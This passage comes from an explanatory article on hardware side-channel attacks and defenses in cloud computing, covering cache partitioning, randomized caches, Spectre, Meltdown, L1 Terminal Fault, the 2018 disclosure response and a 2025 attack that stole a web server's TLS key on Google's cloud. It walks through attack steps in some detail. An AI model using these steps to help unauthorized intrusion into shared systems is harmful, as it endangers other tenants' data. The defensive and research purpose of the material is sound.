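Suppose a masked selection writes a if a secret bit is 1 and b if it is 0, always to the same place, and the attacker has chosen inputs so that only a resembles an address. The prefetcher will load an extra cache line only if the bit was 1, and the attacker can detect that through the cache. This leaks the bit even though the program itself never used the secret as an address. In *GoFetch*, Chen, Wang and colleagues exploited this prefetcher on Apple processors to extract keys from constant-time implementations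 of four cryptographic methods, two of them post-quantum. Their *GoFetch* website reports that follow-up work in December 2024 demonstrated leaks through Intel's version of the prefetcher.

Chip makers now offer some timing guarantees. Arm introduced a mode called DIT in 2020, and Intel introduced one called DOIT in 2022. When a program turns on either mode, the instructions on a published list are guaranteed to take the same time whatever data they process. Intel's mode also disables the data-dependent prefetcher. RISC-V, an open processor design, has a similar guarantee that is always on. Neither Intel's mode nor the rules themselves protect against frequency changes such as those behind Hertzbleed.

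The guarantees are also meant to cover future chips, which matters because cryptographic code often stays in use longer than the processors it was tested on. Arm has weakened its guarantee by repeatedly removing instructions from the list. Intel's list has stayed essentially the same, but the company expects the mode to slow future processors more than current ones.

Arranz-Olmos and colleagues found little use of either mode by 2025. Linux turns on Arm's, and the Go programming language offers a way to turn on Intel's. One Linux developer objected that Intel's announcement "looks exactly like a CPU vulnerability". Ordinary compilers don't track which data is secret, so they cannot restrict secrets to the listed instructions. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues added a check for this restriction to Jasmin. Changing code to pass the check hardly slowed highly optimized code, but it slowed some simpler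 code substantially.

### Why the approach suited cryptography

Despite these leaks, constant-time programming has made key theft much harder, and cryptography was unusually well suited to it. The code that handles keys is small. Schneider and colleagues needed only 11 algorithms to cover encryption, message authentication, signatures and key exchange. Relatively few people maintain that code, and fixing a library protects every program that adopts the new version. A survey of 27 libraries could therefore cover much of the open-source software that matters.

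Programmers also know what to protect. A key is a known group of bytes that enters the program at a known point, so a programmer can label it for Jasmin or mark it for Valgrind. The extra work is usually acceptable because a server spends only part of its time on cryptography. Repaired square-and-multiply needs only a third more operations, and AES instructions made the safe version faster than the table-based version it replaced.

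HackerOne's search, which leaked over the network, would have been much harder to make constant-time, because the secret was the text of all the confidential reports and the search would have had to do the maximum amount of work for every query. Constant-time cryptography normally treats length as public, but users of a language model may want to keep even the lengths of their prompts and answers secret.

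## Dividing the hardware between tenants

A cloud provider cannot make its customers write constant-time code, but it can limit what their programs share. Partitioning reserves a fixed share of a resource for each tenant. Researchers have concentrated on partitioning the last-level cache, because tenants on separate cores still compete for it. Cloud companies have mostly left that cache undivided and given tenants separate cores instead.

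### Dividing a cache by memory address

The hypervisor chooses which physical memory each VM receives, and physical addresses determine cache sets, so a provider can divide a cache in software. Consider a cache slice with 2,048 sets of 64-byte lines. Bits 0 to 5 of an address select the byte within a line, and bits 6 to 16 select the set. All addresses in a 4 kB page share the bits from 12 upward, and the five of these that help select the set, bits 12 to 16, are the page's color. Five bits allow 32 colors, and pages of different colors never map to the same set. With page coloring, the hypervisor might give one tenant only pages of the first 16 colors and another only pages of the other 16, so that neither could evict the other's lines.

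*STEALTHMEM* (Kim, Peinado and Mainar-Ruiz, 2012) uses coloring to protect a small amount of data. It reserves one or more pages per core for secrets and restricts other programs' use of memory with the same colors. This slowed standard benchmark programs by 5.9% on average and 16% at worst, according to *CATalyst* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2016). CacheBar, from *A Software Approach to Defeating Side Channels in Last-Level Caches* (Zhou, Reiter and Zhang, 2016), also works in software. It controls which of a tenant's pages the cache may hold and keeps tenants from sharing cache lines even when they share memory.

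*DAWG* (Kiriansky, Lebedev and colleagues, 2018) describes several drawbacks of coloring. A tenant who gets an eighth of the cache must also get an eighth of the memory, whether or not the tenant needs that much. On a server with 512 GB, that would be 64 GB. To change the shares later, the hypervisor has to copy data to pages of other colors. Coloring also rules out 2 MB pages, because each one contains every color. VMs with large workloads run noticeably slower without these pages. A provider who does not know Intel's unpublished formula for assigning addresses to cache slices also has fewer colors it can safely use.

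### Dividing a cache by way

A processor can instead give each tenant some of the ways in every set. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT), which appeared in server chips in 2014, does this. The hypervisor defines a few "classes of service", lists the ways that each class may use, and assigns cores to classes. After a miss, the processor can put the new line only in the ways that belong to the core's class. CAT works with large pages and does not require the slice formula. Intel designed it to stop a program that uses a lot of cache from slowing down the others.

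Dividing a cache by ways becomes harder as the number of tenants grows. Liu and colleagues tested an eight-core Intel chip with a 20 MB, 20-way cache, so each way held 1 MB. Ten tenants would get two ways, or 2 MB, each. A program that repeatedly used three lines from the same set would then miss constantly, even if the rest of its 2 MB were empty. The chip also supported only four classes of service, so it could not have given ten tenants separate partitions.

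Newer chips have more cores but not necessarily more ways. *On the Effectiveness of Intel's CAT as a Side-Channel Mitigation Technology* (Wieczorkiewicz, Branco and Lee, 2024) used a 24-core Intel chip with 11 ways and, in the configuration used, eight classes. A provider that rented each core of that chip to a different customer would have more than twice as many tenants as ways. Amazon's Graviton5 has 192 cores and 192 MB of level 3 cache, according to InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026). An equal division would give each core 1 MB, but dividing the cache by way among 192 single-core tenants would take at least 192 ways. Fixed shares also waste cache space, because a busy tenant cannot use what an idle one leaves empty.

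Liu and colleagues got around the shortage of classes by protecting only a few pages per tenant. Their system, CATalyst, reserves two of the 20 ways, which hold 512 pages of 4 kB. When the machine starts, the hypervisor switches a core to a special class that can fill only those two ways, reads the pages into them, and switches the core back. No customer's program ever runs in that class, so none can push the pages out. Programs can still read them, because CAT restricts where a core puts new lines but not which lines it can hit. Each VM can request up to eight of these pages for its sensitive code and data.

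The researchers tested this with a version of GnuPG that used square-and-multiply. Without protection, one cache set showed a clear pattern of squaring operations, which disappeared when GnuPG kept its square and multiply functions in protected pages. Losing two cache ways slowed two benchmark suites by 0.7% and 0.5% on average, though one program slowed by 6.5%. AES encryption ran 17.5% slower when the program moved its tables into protected pages for every 5 kB of data, but the slowdown was negligible when it did so for every 500 kB.

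CATalyst still depends on programmers to identify the secrets and change the code. Eight pages hold 32 kB, which is plenty for AES tables, but the KV cache of the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier would need 80 pages for a single token.

### Leaks that partitions leave open

CAT alone leaves several gaps. A tenant who shares a memory page with the victim can still use Flush+Reload, because CAT allows hits in all of the cache's ways. The cache also keeps a few bits per set that record which lines a program used recently, and uses them to choose what to evict next. If two tenants' reads update the same bits, one tenant's activity can change which of the other's lines the cache evicts.

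Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues found a more direct gap in CAT, which divides the cache's data but not the snoop filter, the directory that Zhao and colleagues exploited on Cloud Run. Wieczorkiewicz's team gave one VM seven of the 11 ways and another VM the remaining four, then built a covert channel between them through the snoop filter. The channel worked as fast and as reliably as it had without the partition, though the test did not steal a secret. Intel confirmed to the team that it does not intend CAT as a defense against last-level cache attacks.

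DAWG, a proposed processor change, closes more of these gaps. Every memory access carries a number that identifies the tenant, and the cache uses only that tenant's ways, both to look up data and to store new data. Each tenant also has its own bits to guide evictions. If two tenants read the same shared page, each gets its own copy in the cache.

Kiriansky and colleagues simulated an eight-core processor with a 16-way last-level cache. With half the ways, general-purpose parallel programs ran at most 2% slower, and programs that analyze large graphs ran up to 15% slower. With only two of the 16 ways and a quarter of the level 2 cache, most of the general-purpose programs ran 4% to 7% slower, and one ran 12% slower. The slowdown depends heavily on whether the data just fits in the cache. Reserving a single way for the operating system slowed one graph program by 30% at one graph size, but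 had no effect when the graph was half or twice that size.

DAWG can serve no more tenants at once than the cache has ways, so any others would have to take turns, with the ways flushed between turns. On chips with non-inclusive caches, a tenant with one core could do without the last-level cache, but the provider would still have to divide the directory between tenants. DAWG also doesn't stop tenants from competing for memory bandwidth and for the links between cores, and TLBs would need a similar mechanism.

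Partitioning the hardware between tenants also can't stop a service from leaking secrets through its own response times. Suppose a request makes the service read a table entry that depends on a secret, and the entry stays in the service's own part of the cache. An attacker then sends a second request that reads an entry they choose, and a fast reply suggests that both requests read the same entry. To prevent this, the service has to pad its response times, clear its cache between requests or separate its own users, as per-user prefix caches do for language models.

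### Hiding the mapping

Randomized caches let tenants share every set but make eviction sets hard to find. CEASER, a design from 2018, encrypts each physical address inside the processor and uses the result to choose the set. It periodically changes the key and gradually moves the lines to their new sets, so an attacker has to find an eviction set and use it before the key changes.

This protection depended on the known search methods being slow. The number of reads they needed grew with the square of the number of lines in the cache. A 20 MB cache has about 328,000 lines, so a search would take on the order of 100 billion reads. Within a year, researchers had methods that needed only a modest multiple of 328,000 reads. To protect against these methods, CEASER would have had to move lines much more often, which would have reduced performance.

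ScatterCache (2019) scrambles addresses differently for each way and each tenant. Two lines that map to the same slot in one way usually map to different slots in the others, so no small group of addresses reliably evicts a chosen line. Attackers settled for probable evictions instead. They filled part of the cache, discarded any of their lines that evicted each other, let the victim run, and checked which of the remaining lines had been evicted. Each evicted line shared a slot with one of the victim's lines in at least one way. By 2021 this method had produced usable eviction sets much faster than ScatterCache's designers had expected.

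A later design almost eliminates competition within sets by evicting a random line from the whole cache. It slows programs by about 2% and needs 17% to 20% more storage. An attacker can still estimate how much of the cache a victim is using, because the victim's loads still evict some of the attacker's lines. Hu and Lee (2023), in *Random and Safe Cache Architecture to Defeat Cache Timing Attacks*, concluded that no earlier defense covered every kind of cache timing attack. They proposed loading lines that the program will probably need later instead of the one it has just requested, so that changes in the cache no longer match the program's reads.

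### Taking turns

If tenants use a core one after another, the hypervisor can flush the core's private caches at each switch, so the next tenant finds no traces there. This adds little overhead if switches are rare. A 32 kB level 1 cache holds 512 lines. Even refilling them one at a time from the last-level cache, at 33 nanoseconds each, would take about 17 microseconds, which is less than 0.1% of the 30-millisecond turn that Xen normally gave each VM. Flushing does not protect the last-level cache, because tenants on different cores use it simultaneously.

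The scheduler can also limit how often tenants interrupt each other. Zhang and colleagues stole a key by repeatedly interrupting the victim, and *Nomad* (Moon, Sekar and Reiter, 2015) recounts that other researchers then modified Xen's scheduler to restrict such interruptions. If every VM could run for at least one millisecond at a time, the attacker would get at most 200 measurements of the victim's 200-millisecond calculation, instead of about 12,000. Each measurement would cover three or four squaring or multiplication steps, too many for the attacker to read the key bit by bit.

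Nomad moves VMs between machines so that no two tenants stay together for long. Moon and colleagues assume that a victim leaks K bits in each period that it shares a machine with an attacker. In their example, two victim VMs and three attacker VMs move among three machines for three periods. If the victims hold different secrets and the attacker's VMs do not pool their results, the attacker gets at most 2K bits of any one secret. If both victims hold the same key and the attacker's VMs do pool their results, the attacker gets 6K bits. The researchers recommend additional defenses against attacks that finish within minutes, which would include the 19-second attack on Cloud Run.

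The developers of seL4, a mathematically verified kernel, later combined dividing the hardware by space and by time in a design they call time protection. It colors memory to divide the shared cache and gives each tenant a separate copy of the kernel, because the kernel's own code also leaves traces in the cache. At each switch, it flushes the core's private state. The flush takes longer if the previous tenant modified many cache lines, so its duration would leak information about that tenant. To prevent this, the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next tenant. Time protection has the same drawbacks as coloring, and it cannot stop tenants on different cores from slowing each other's access to memory.

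### What clouds deployed

By 2015, cloud providers routinely avoided sharing cores between customers, according to *How to steal encryption keys* (2015), a post on the microkerneldude blog by seL4 developer Gernot Heiser. He wrote that giving each customer a whole processor would bankrupt a provider, because most VMs use only a few cores and the rest would stand idle. A customer who needed one core would use about 0.5% of a Graviton5.

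On chips whose cores run two threads each, AWS always allocates both threads of a core to the same VM. AWS (2024) details this rule in a security paper on Nitro, the hardware and software that run its VMs. The table shows what different kinds of VM may share.

| VM on EC2 | Cores | Caches it may share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smaller sizes | Its own | Last-level cache, depending on the chip and VM size |
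| Ordinary, large enough to fill every core around a level 3 cache | Its own | None |
| Burstable (such as T3 and T4g) | May take turns with other VMs | Last-level cache; the hypervisor clears core state at each switch |
| A1, a type with no level 3 cache | Its own | Level 2 cache |

Nitro shows VMs the real layout of the chip, so a customer can tell which instance size avoids sharing a level 3 cache. On a typical server with two Intel chips, that is half the largest size. AWS repeats the general rule in its current documentation. Microsoft's hypervisor can enforce a weaker version of this rule through core scheduling, which lets different VMs take turns on a core but not run on its two threads at the same time.

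AWS also sells Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts, which keep other customers off the machine. Google's sole-tenant nodes and Microsoft's Azure Dedicated Host do the same. The extra cost depends mainly on how much of the machine the customer can use. Someone who rents a 96-core host to run a four-core program pays for 24 times as many cores as the program needs.

In 2026 AWS introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of the hypervisor that keeps VMs apart, on all its Graviton5 VMs. It comes with a machine-checked proof 330,000 lines long. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists the proved properties, which include the absence of unauthorized information flow between VMs. The list does not mention timing. Wilson compares the proof's rigor to that of the seL4 proof, which did not cover timing, so customers should not assume that the new proof rules out cache attacks.

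### Why whole cores won

A rule against sharing cores protects the level 1 cache, usually the level 2 cache, the TLBs and the branch predictors, even against leaks that nobody has found yet. Fine partitioning needs a separate mechanism for each structure, and an attacker can exploit any structure the designer misses, as the attack on CAT's undivided directory shows. Customers also don't have to change their programs, and they get steadier performance. Providers already sold VMs by the number of virtual processors, so they could allocate whole cores without changing what they sold.

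An EC2 study of a program called Bolt gives some experimental support for this choice. Bolt measured how much its neighbors slowed it down and correctly identified the characteristics of 385 out of 436 workloads, usually within seconds. Cache partitioning made it less accurate but did not stop it. *Uncovering the Security Implications of Cloud Multi-Tenancy with Bolt* concludes that a provider has to keep different applications on separate cores, which wastes significant capacity. Cloud companies accepted that waste for most VMs and kept burstable ones for customers who prefer a lower price.

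Giving each tenant whole cores does not prevent attacks through the last-level cache, which cores share. AWS argues that most processor side-channel attacks have relied on sharing a core, but the attacks on EC2 in 2015 and on Cloud Run in 2024 did not. Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues knew of no major cloud that had announced using CAT against such attacks. A small VM therefore still depends for protection on constant-time code and on the difficulty of measuring a noisy cache.

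## Spectre, Meltdown and the cloud industry's response

The cache attacks described so far worked only on code that used a secret to choose which addresses it read. On January 3, 2018, researchers published two kinds of attack, Spectre and Meltdown, that could expose data even if the program handling it never used it to choose an address. In both, the processor runs some instructions ahead of time and then cancels them, but traces of secret data stay in its cache. A related flaw, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), followed in August and mattered more to clouds, because one VM could use it to read another's data.

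### Transient execution

A read from main memory takes hundreds of cycles, so processors start later instructions early to avoid sitting idle. If the program's next step depends on a value that has not arrived, the processor predicts the outcome from what happened before, saves a copy of its registers (the small stores that hold the values in use) and continues along the predicted path. It keeps the results if the prediction was right, and otherwise restores the registers and takes the other path. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the processor in one laptop could run 188 simple instructions before it finished a check that should have stopped it.

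Researchers call the canceled instructions transient. They have no effect on the program's results, but the processor does not undo their changes to the cache. If a transient instruction loaded a line, the line stays in the cache, and anyone who can time cache accesses can detect it. Processor designers had assumed that wrong predictions were harmless because the program's results were unaffected.

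### Spectre

The first variant of Spectre exploits code like this:

```
if x < length of A:
    s = A[x]
    p = 4096 × s
    read B[p]
```

A and B are arrays in the victim's memory, and x is a number that the attacker supplies, for example in a request to the operating system. The first line is a safety check to stop anyone reading past the end of A. Suppose A has 16 one-byte entries, and a password is stored 1,000 bytes after the start of A. The password begins with the letter S, which computers store as the number 83.

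The attacker first supplies valid values of x until the processor predicts that the check will succeed. The attacker then ensures that the length of A is not in the cache and supplies x = 1,000. While the processor waits for the length, it continues past the check, reads 83 from the password, multiplies it by 4,096 and loads position 339,968 of B. When the length arrives, the processor cancels these steps, but the line from B stays in the cache. The attacker times a read at each of the 256 positions that s could have selected. Only the read at position 339,968 is fast, which reveals the letter. An attacker who cannot read B can use Prime+Probe instead.

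Kocher and colleagues read about 10 KB per second this way within a single program. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read the memory of the browser process running it.

The second variant exploits indirect branches, which are jumps to an address that the program looks up. The processor predicts the destination from earlier jumps, and on the chips the researchers tested, jumps in one program affected predictions in another. An attacker could therefore train the predictor in their own program so that the victim would transiently run a fragment of its own code, which the attacker had chosen because it leaked data.

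Horn (2018), of Google's security research team Project Zero, used the second variant from inside a VM to read the host machine's memory at about 1,500 bytes per second. The attack needed 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a machine with 64 GiB of memory and was written for one outdated version of the host's software. Copying all 64 GiB at that speed would take almost a year and a half, so an attacker would have to locate the valuable data first.

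Even if an encryption routine is written as constant-time code, with no secret-dependent addresses, an unrelated array lookup elsewhere in the same program can still transiently read the key and leak it.

### Meltdown

Meltdown works without any leaking code in the victim. Operating systems used to include the memory of the kernel, their most privileged part, in every program's address space, which made switching between program and kernel faster. They marked this memory as off-limits to the program, and the processor raised an error if the program tried to read it. Many Intel processors, however, fetched the data anyway and ran a few more instructions before the error took effect.

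*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack in three steps. The attacker's program reads a forbidden address. A transient instruction then uses the value at that address to choose which of 256 memory pages to access. Finally, the attacker times an access to each page to see which one is in the cache. Giving each possible value its own page keeps the prefetcher from loading neighboring entries and confusing the result.

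On Linux, the kernel's memory included a map of all the machine's physical memory, so an attacker using Meltdown could read all of it. The fastest version of the attack copied 503 KB per second with 0.02% of bytes wrong. At that rate, copying 16 GB would take about nine hours. In one test, the attack recovered passwords saved in Firefox. A conventional cache attack shows only which 64-byte line a victim used, whereas Meltdown reads the data itself. Lipp and colleagues could not make Meltdown work on AMD or Arm processors.

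The researchers ran Meltdown in VMs on EC2 and on a smaller cloud, DigitalOcean, without touching other customers' memory. How much a real attacker could have read depended on how the provider separated its customers. Containers, a lighter alternative to VMs, share one kernel, so a program in one container could read the memory of all the others on the machine. A program in a VM that used paravirtualization, an older Xen mode, could also read other VMs' memory. A fully virtualized VM has its own kernel and its own view of memory, and Meltdown could read only what was in that view.

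### The first patches

The main defense against Meltdown, kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), blocks the attack's first step by removing nearly all kernel memory from the address space that a program uses. The forbidden address then no longer leads to any data. KPTI is older than Meltdown, as *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) points out. Researchers had developed it, under the name KAISER, to stop a weaker attack that revealed where the kernel was in memory. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that it also stopped Meltdown, except for a few kilobytes of kernel memory that Intel's design requires in every program's address space. The drawback is that the processor has to switch page tables each time a program calls the kernel, for instance to send a network packet.

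KPTI doesn't stop Spectre, because the victim's code reads memory it is allowed to read. To defend against the first variant, developers have to find and change each dangerous array lookup. One method is to mask the index x, much as constant-time code masks a secret, so that even a transient instruction can't read past the end of the array.

Chip makers addressed the second variant with new microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor. The update let operating systems restrict or clear the branch predictor, so that an attacker's training of it would not carry over to the victim. In *Protecting our Google Cloud customers from new vulnerabilities without impacting performance*, Treynor Sloss (2018) wrote that for months Google saw no alternative to turning off the vulnerable processor features. In Google's tests, turning them off slowed many applications considerably and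 made an application's speed depend on what else was running on its core.

Paul Turner, a Google engineer, then invented retpoline, short for "return trampoline". It replaces each indirect branch with a return instruction, which the processor predicts separately. The program sets that prediction so the processor runs ahead into a harmless loop until the real destination is available. The attacker can still train the branch predictor, but the victim no longer uses it for these branches. Providers could add retpoline by recompiling their software, without new microcode.

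### Seven months of secrecy

Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, and other researchers found them independently. Project Zero normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. According to SecurityWeek, the companies involved told the US Congress that Project Zero had extended the deadline because the flaws and their fixes were complex.

Google learned of the problem from its own staff. It began installing protections against Meltdown and the first Spectre variant in September and had covered all three known variants by December. Its customers did not have to restart anything, because Google could use live migration to move a running VM to another machine while it updated the original machine.

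The news leaked six days before the planned date, when the other large clouds had not quite finished their updates. Microsoft had already updated most of Azure, and many customers had restarted their VMs during scheduled maintenance. According to Microsoft's *Securing Azure customers from CPU vulnerability*, the company now stopped letting customers choose when to restart and began restarting the remaining VMs automatically at 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on January 3. Virtualization Review's *Processor Security Flaw Prompts Assurances from Top Cloud Providers* (2018) reported that AWS at first said it had protected all but a very small percentage of EC2 VMs and would protect the rest within hours. Two days later, AWS's *Processor Speculative Execution Research Disclosure* (2018) stated that the company had protected every EC2 VM from other VMs on the same server.

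Customers still had to update the operating systems inside their VMs, because a patched hypervisor does not protect programs in the same VM from each other. AWS made an exception for most of its managed databases. Each database VM served one customer, who could not run other code on it, so there was no hostile program to guard against.

Smaller providers had received no warning. Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* describes how Scaleway, a French company, contacted its competitors OVH and Packet to pool what they knew. DigitalOcean, Linode, Vultr and others joined a shared chat channel, and AWS eventually joined too. A Packet executive said the channel replaced "a painfully slow game of telephone". Linode (2018), in its log of the response, blamed incomplete information from hardware makers. It offered customers a Linux kernel with KPTI on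 January 5. A Swiss provider, cloudscale.ch (2018), did not install retpoline until February 26. Exoscale, another provider, complained of Intel's "poor communication" in its *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations* and reported that only one of its sites was protected against all the published flaws.

Developers of the BSD operating systems also had little notice, learning of the flaws about eleven days before the leak, according to the Linux news site LWN. The companies had not told the US government's computer emergency team or CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of such flaws.

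In July 2018, Art Manion of CERT/CC told the US Senate that the disclosure of Spectre and Meltdown had been "reasonably successful", because competitors had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once (Manion, 2018, *Written Testimony of Art Manion*). But he thought the companies had put too much emphasis on secrecy. Hints had been public since November 2017, and he doubted that a secret of this size could have lasted much longer. CERT/CC usually informs more organizations and accepts a higher risk of leaks.

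Manion also listed faulty patches. Some Intel microcode made computers unstable, one Windows update kept certain AMD machines from starting, and the first Meltdown fix for Windows 7 let any user read kernel memory and take over the computer. He attributed the faults to the problem's complexity and, in some cases, to a lack of time. He doubted that patching would benefit a computer that runs only its owner's programs. Cloud providers had the most to gain from patching because they run code from strangers.

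### What the patches cost

The large providers said most customers would notice nothing. Google reported no complaints, AWS saw no "meaningful" effect on the overwhelming majority of EC2 workloads, and Microsoft expected a small set of customers to have slower networking. None of them published figures with these statements. But Data Center Knowledge reported that AWS users noticed slowdowns after the patches. Epic Games also blamed the Meltdown fix for login problems in its game Fortnite and published a chart showing a sharp rise in processor use on one of its servers.

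In *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, Schneier (2018) gave an early estimate that the Meltdown patch could reduce a computer's performance by almost a third. The Linux vendor Red Hat measured its first combined patches that January. Transaction databases and other programs that constantly call the kernel slowed by 8% to 19%, while scientific calculations, which rarely call it, slowed by 2% to 5%. This range helps reconcile the providers' and customers' accounts. A typical VM can absorb a slowdown of a few percent because it uses only part of its processor time, but a game server already near its limit cannot.

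### L1 Terminal Fault

The processor translates a VM's memory addresses twice. It first uses the VM's own page tables to convert a program's virtual address into what the VM treats as a physical address. It then uses a second set of tables, controlled by the hypervisor, to find the real location. The second step keeps the VMs' memory separate because a VM cannot change those tables.

Each entry in a page table has a "present" bit, which is 0 if the page is not in memory. On affected Intel processors, reading such a page stops the translation with an error. But *Foreshadow-NG* (Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) explains that the processor still checks the level 1 cache for data at the address in the entry. It skips the hypervisor's tables and treats the address as a real physical one. If the data is in the cache, transient instructions can use and leak it as in Meltdown.

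A malicious VM can exploit L1TF because it controls its own page tables. It writes any address it likes into an entry and sets the present bit to 0. It can then read whatever is in its core's level 1 cache, including data that belongs to the hypervisor or another customer. The security company Cyberus Technology built a demonstration that reliably copied hypervisor memory from inside a VM. KPTI does not help, because L1TF lets the attacker read memory that is not mapped in its address space.

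The practical defenses leave this flaw in place and try to keep other people's secrets out of the cache. The hypervisor can flush the level 1 cache each time it hands a core to a VM. But if the core runs two threads at once, which Intel calls hyperthreading, a VM on the other thread can load new data into the cache after the flush. Core scheduling prevents this by keeping other customers' VMs off the second thread. The table follows the analysis in *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues.

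| Defenses | Whose data a malicious VM can still read |
|---|---|
| Core scheduling or no hyperthreading, without flushing | The hypervisor's and other VMs' |
| Flushing at every switch to a VM | The hypervisor's and other VMs' |
| Flushing and core scheduling | The hypervisor's |
| Flushing and no hyperthreading | Only its own |

Even with flushing and core scheduling, the hypervisor can run on one thread of a core while an attacker's VM runs on the other. In 2025 Hertogh and colleagues exploited this overlap on Google's cloud, although Linux developers had doubted that anyone could exploit one so short. A stricter rule would stop the second thread whenever the hypervisor runs, but Hertogh and colleagues describe the overhead as high.

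The more often a VM hands control to the hypervisor, the more time it loses to flushing. At the 17 microseconds per refill calculated earlier, a VM that switched 1,000 times per second would lose at most about 1.7% of its time, and one that switched 10,000 times per second could lose up to 17%. Linux therefore offers a setting that skips the flush if the hypervisor has run only code that developers have checked for this risk. Turning off hyperthreading costs a provider more, because it halves the number of threads that each core can offer to customers.

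Providers that already gave each VM whole cores, as AWS did for most of its VMs, had less to change.

### New variants and lasting fixes

Researchers kept finding other parts of the processor from which transient instructions could read data. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) exploited the store buffer, which holds values that a program has recently written. The attack let an ordinary program read data that the kernel had just written.

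In July 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Retbleed, which undermined retpoline. Retpoline relies on the processor's separate prediction for return instructions. On some Intel and AMD chips, the researchers could instead make the processor predict returns from the ordinary branch predictor, which an attacker can train. They measured that the patches slowed AMD chips by 14% and Intel chips by 39%.

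In August 2023, Daniel Moghimi disclosed Downfall, an attack on Intel's "gather" instruction, which collects values from scattered addresses. He found that the instruction could transiently pass on data that another program on the same core had left in a buffer. Intel issued new microcode and warned that it could slow some programs by up to 50%. The risk of a slowdown was much smaller for programs that did not use the instruction heavily.

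Hertogh and colleagues call most of these patches "spot" mitigations because they block the known ways to exploit a flaw without removing its cause. Such a patch depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. Retpoline relied on returns being safe to predict, and the usual L1TF defense relied on attackers being unable to control what the hypervisor loaded into the cache.

Only a change to the chip removes the cause without an unacceptable slowdown. For Meltdown, a processor can withhold the data until it has checked whether the program may read it. Lipp and colleagues expected this to slow every memory access and suggested a faster design that would separate kernel and program memory by address, so the processor could immediately identify which reads to block. Intel has also corrected L1TF in newer processors. On older ones, software can stop it completely only by turning off the hardware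 support for the second address translation, which slows the machine so much that providers avoid doing it. Cloud providers keep servers for years, so many affected chips were still in use in 2025.

Spectre is harder to remove because it exploits prediction, which processors need for speed. Kocher and colleagues argued that a sound solution would require new processor designs and a clear specification of what a processor may leak. A speaker at a US National Academies workshop said that neither a complete fix nor complete mitigation was feasible. Newer chips make it harder for one program to train another's branch predictor, but developers still have to find and repair the array lookups that the first variant exploits.

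## How the mitigations held in production clouds

Researchers have since tested these defenses on live systems. In August 2025, Hertogh and colleagues disclosed L1TF Reloaded, an attack that read another VM's memory on Google's cloud but not on Amazon's. A year later, a team that included Cloudflare employees described an attack on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs thousands of customers' programs in one process. Both teams attacked only their own workloads.

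### Combining two flaws

Flushing the L1 cache and core scheduling, the usual defenses against L1TF, did not cover the case where the hypervisor ran on one thread of a core while the attacker's VM ran on the other. This gap seemed tolerable because the hypervisor rarely loads customers' secrets on its own, so an attacker would need a way to make it do so.

The first variant of Spectre needs code that transiently reads a secret past the end of an array and then uses the secret to choose another address. Many programs contain code that does only the first step, called a half-Spectre fragment. Developers considered these fragments harmless because they don't reveal the secret by themselves, but they do bring it into the level 1 cache, where L1TF can read it.

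Hertogh and colleagues found a usable fragment after a few hours of reading the code of KVM, the Linux hypervisor that both Google and Amazon build on. One of the requests a VM can send to KVM includes a number that KVM uses to look up an array entry. One thread of the attacker's VM trained the processor to expect a valid number, then sent one far outside the array. The hypervisor transiently loaded memory of the attacker's choice, and the VM's other thread read it with L1TF before the next flush. Core scheduling helped the attack by putting both of the attacker's threads on the same core. In standard Linux, the hypervisor's address space includes all of the machine's physical memory, so the fragment could reach every VM's data.

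Other researchers had described the same combination for the Xen hypervisor in 2019, and one of them demonstrated it on Linux after adding an artificial fragment. Nobody had yet shown that it worked against the unmodified hypervisor of a commercial cloud.

### A web server's key on Google's cloud

The researchers used ordinary customer accounts to rent VMs on sole-tenant hosts, where no other customer's data was at risk. Google and Amazon had given permission and knew when the attacks would take place, but did not tell the researchers which software or defenses they used. Both confirmed that their sole-tenant machines have the same hardware and software as shared ones. The victim VM ran Nginx, a common web server, with default settings. The researchers tried to steal the server's private TLS key, which would let an attacker impersonate the website.

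The attack read about one byte per second. About 95% of the bytes were correct on Amazon's cloud but only about 50% on Google's, because of an extra defense that Google has not described publicly. The researchers assumed that the Google machine had 825 GB of memory. Copying all of it at that speed would take about 26,000 years, so they had to find the key before reading it.

To find the web server's key, the researchers followed pointers, which are addresses stored in one record that give the location of another. They started from the hypervisor's records about the attacker's VM and moved to the list of programs running on the host, then to the victim VM's page tables, the list of programs inside that VM, and finally the web server's memory. One misread pointer could end the search, so they checked their position every few steps. In some lists, for example, each item contains the addresses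 of the next and previous items, so after moving forward they confirmed that the new item pointed back to the old one. They could also check the key, because it consists of two prime numbers and a misread number would almost certainly not be prime.

On mostly idle machines, 25 of 28 runs recovered the whole key, in 14.2 hours on average. Most of that time went into finding the array's location in physical memory, which took from half an hour to three days.

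| Stage | Average time in successful runs |
|---|---|
| Find the array in physical memory | 10.9 hours |
| Find the victim VM | 2.6 hours |
| Find the web server inside it | 0.3 hours |
| Copy the key | 0.4 hours |

The researchers then added three large VMs that constantly used the caches, disk and network, and sent the web server 100 requests per second. All ten runs succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average. Noise had been the main obstacle in the Cloud Run attack, which measured a cache shared by the whole chip. It probably mattered less here because L1TF reads the level 1 cache of the attacker's own core, which core scheduling kept other VMs from using.

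The researchers put both VMs on the same host, so the experiment did not test placement. A real attacker would have to get onto the victim's machine and stay there for most of a day, which rules out short-lived functions as victims. The machine would also need an older Intel chip. Hertogh and colleagues estimated that four of EC2's ten Intel-based general-purpose VM types, and four of 20 Intel-based types on Google's cloud, might run on affected chips. An attacker can request one of these types, but will only reach victims who use the same machines.

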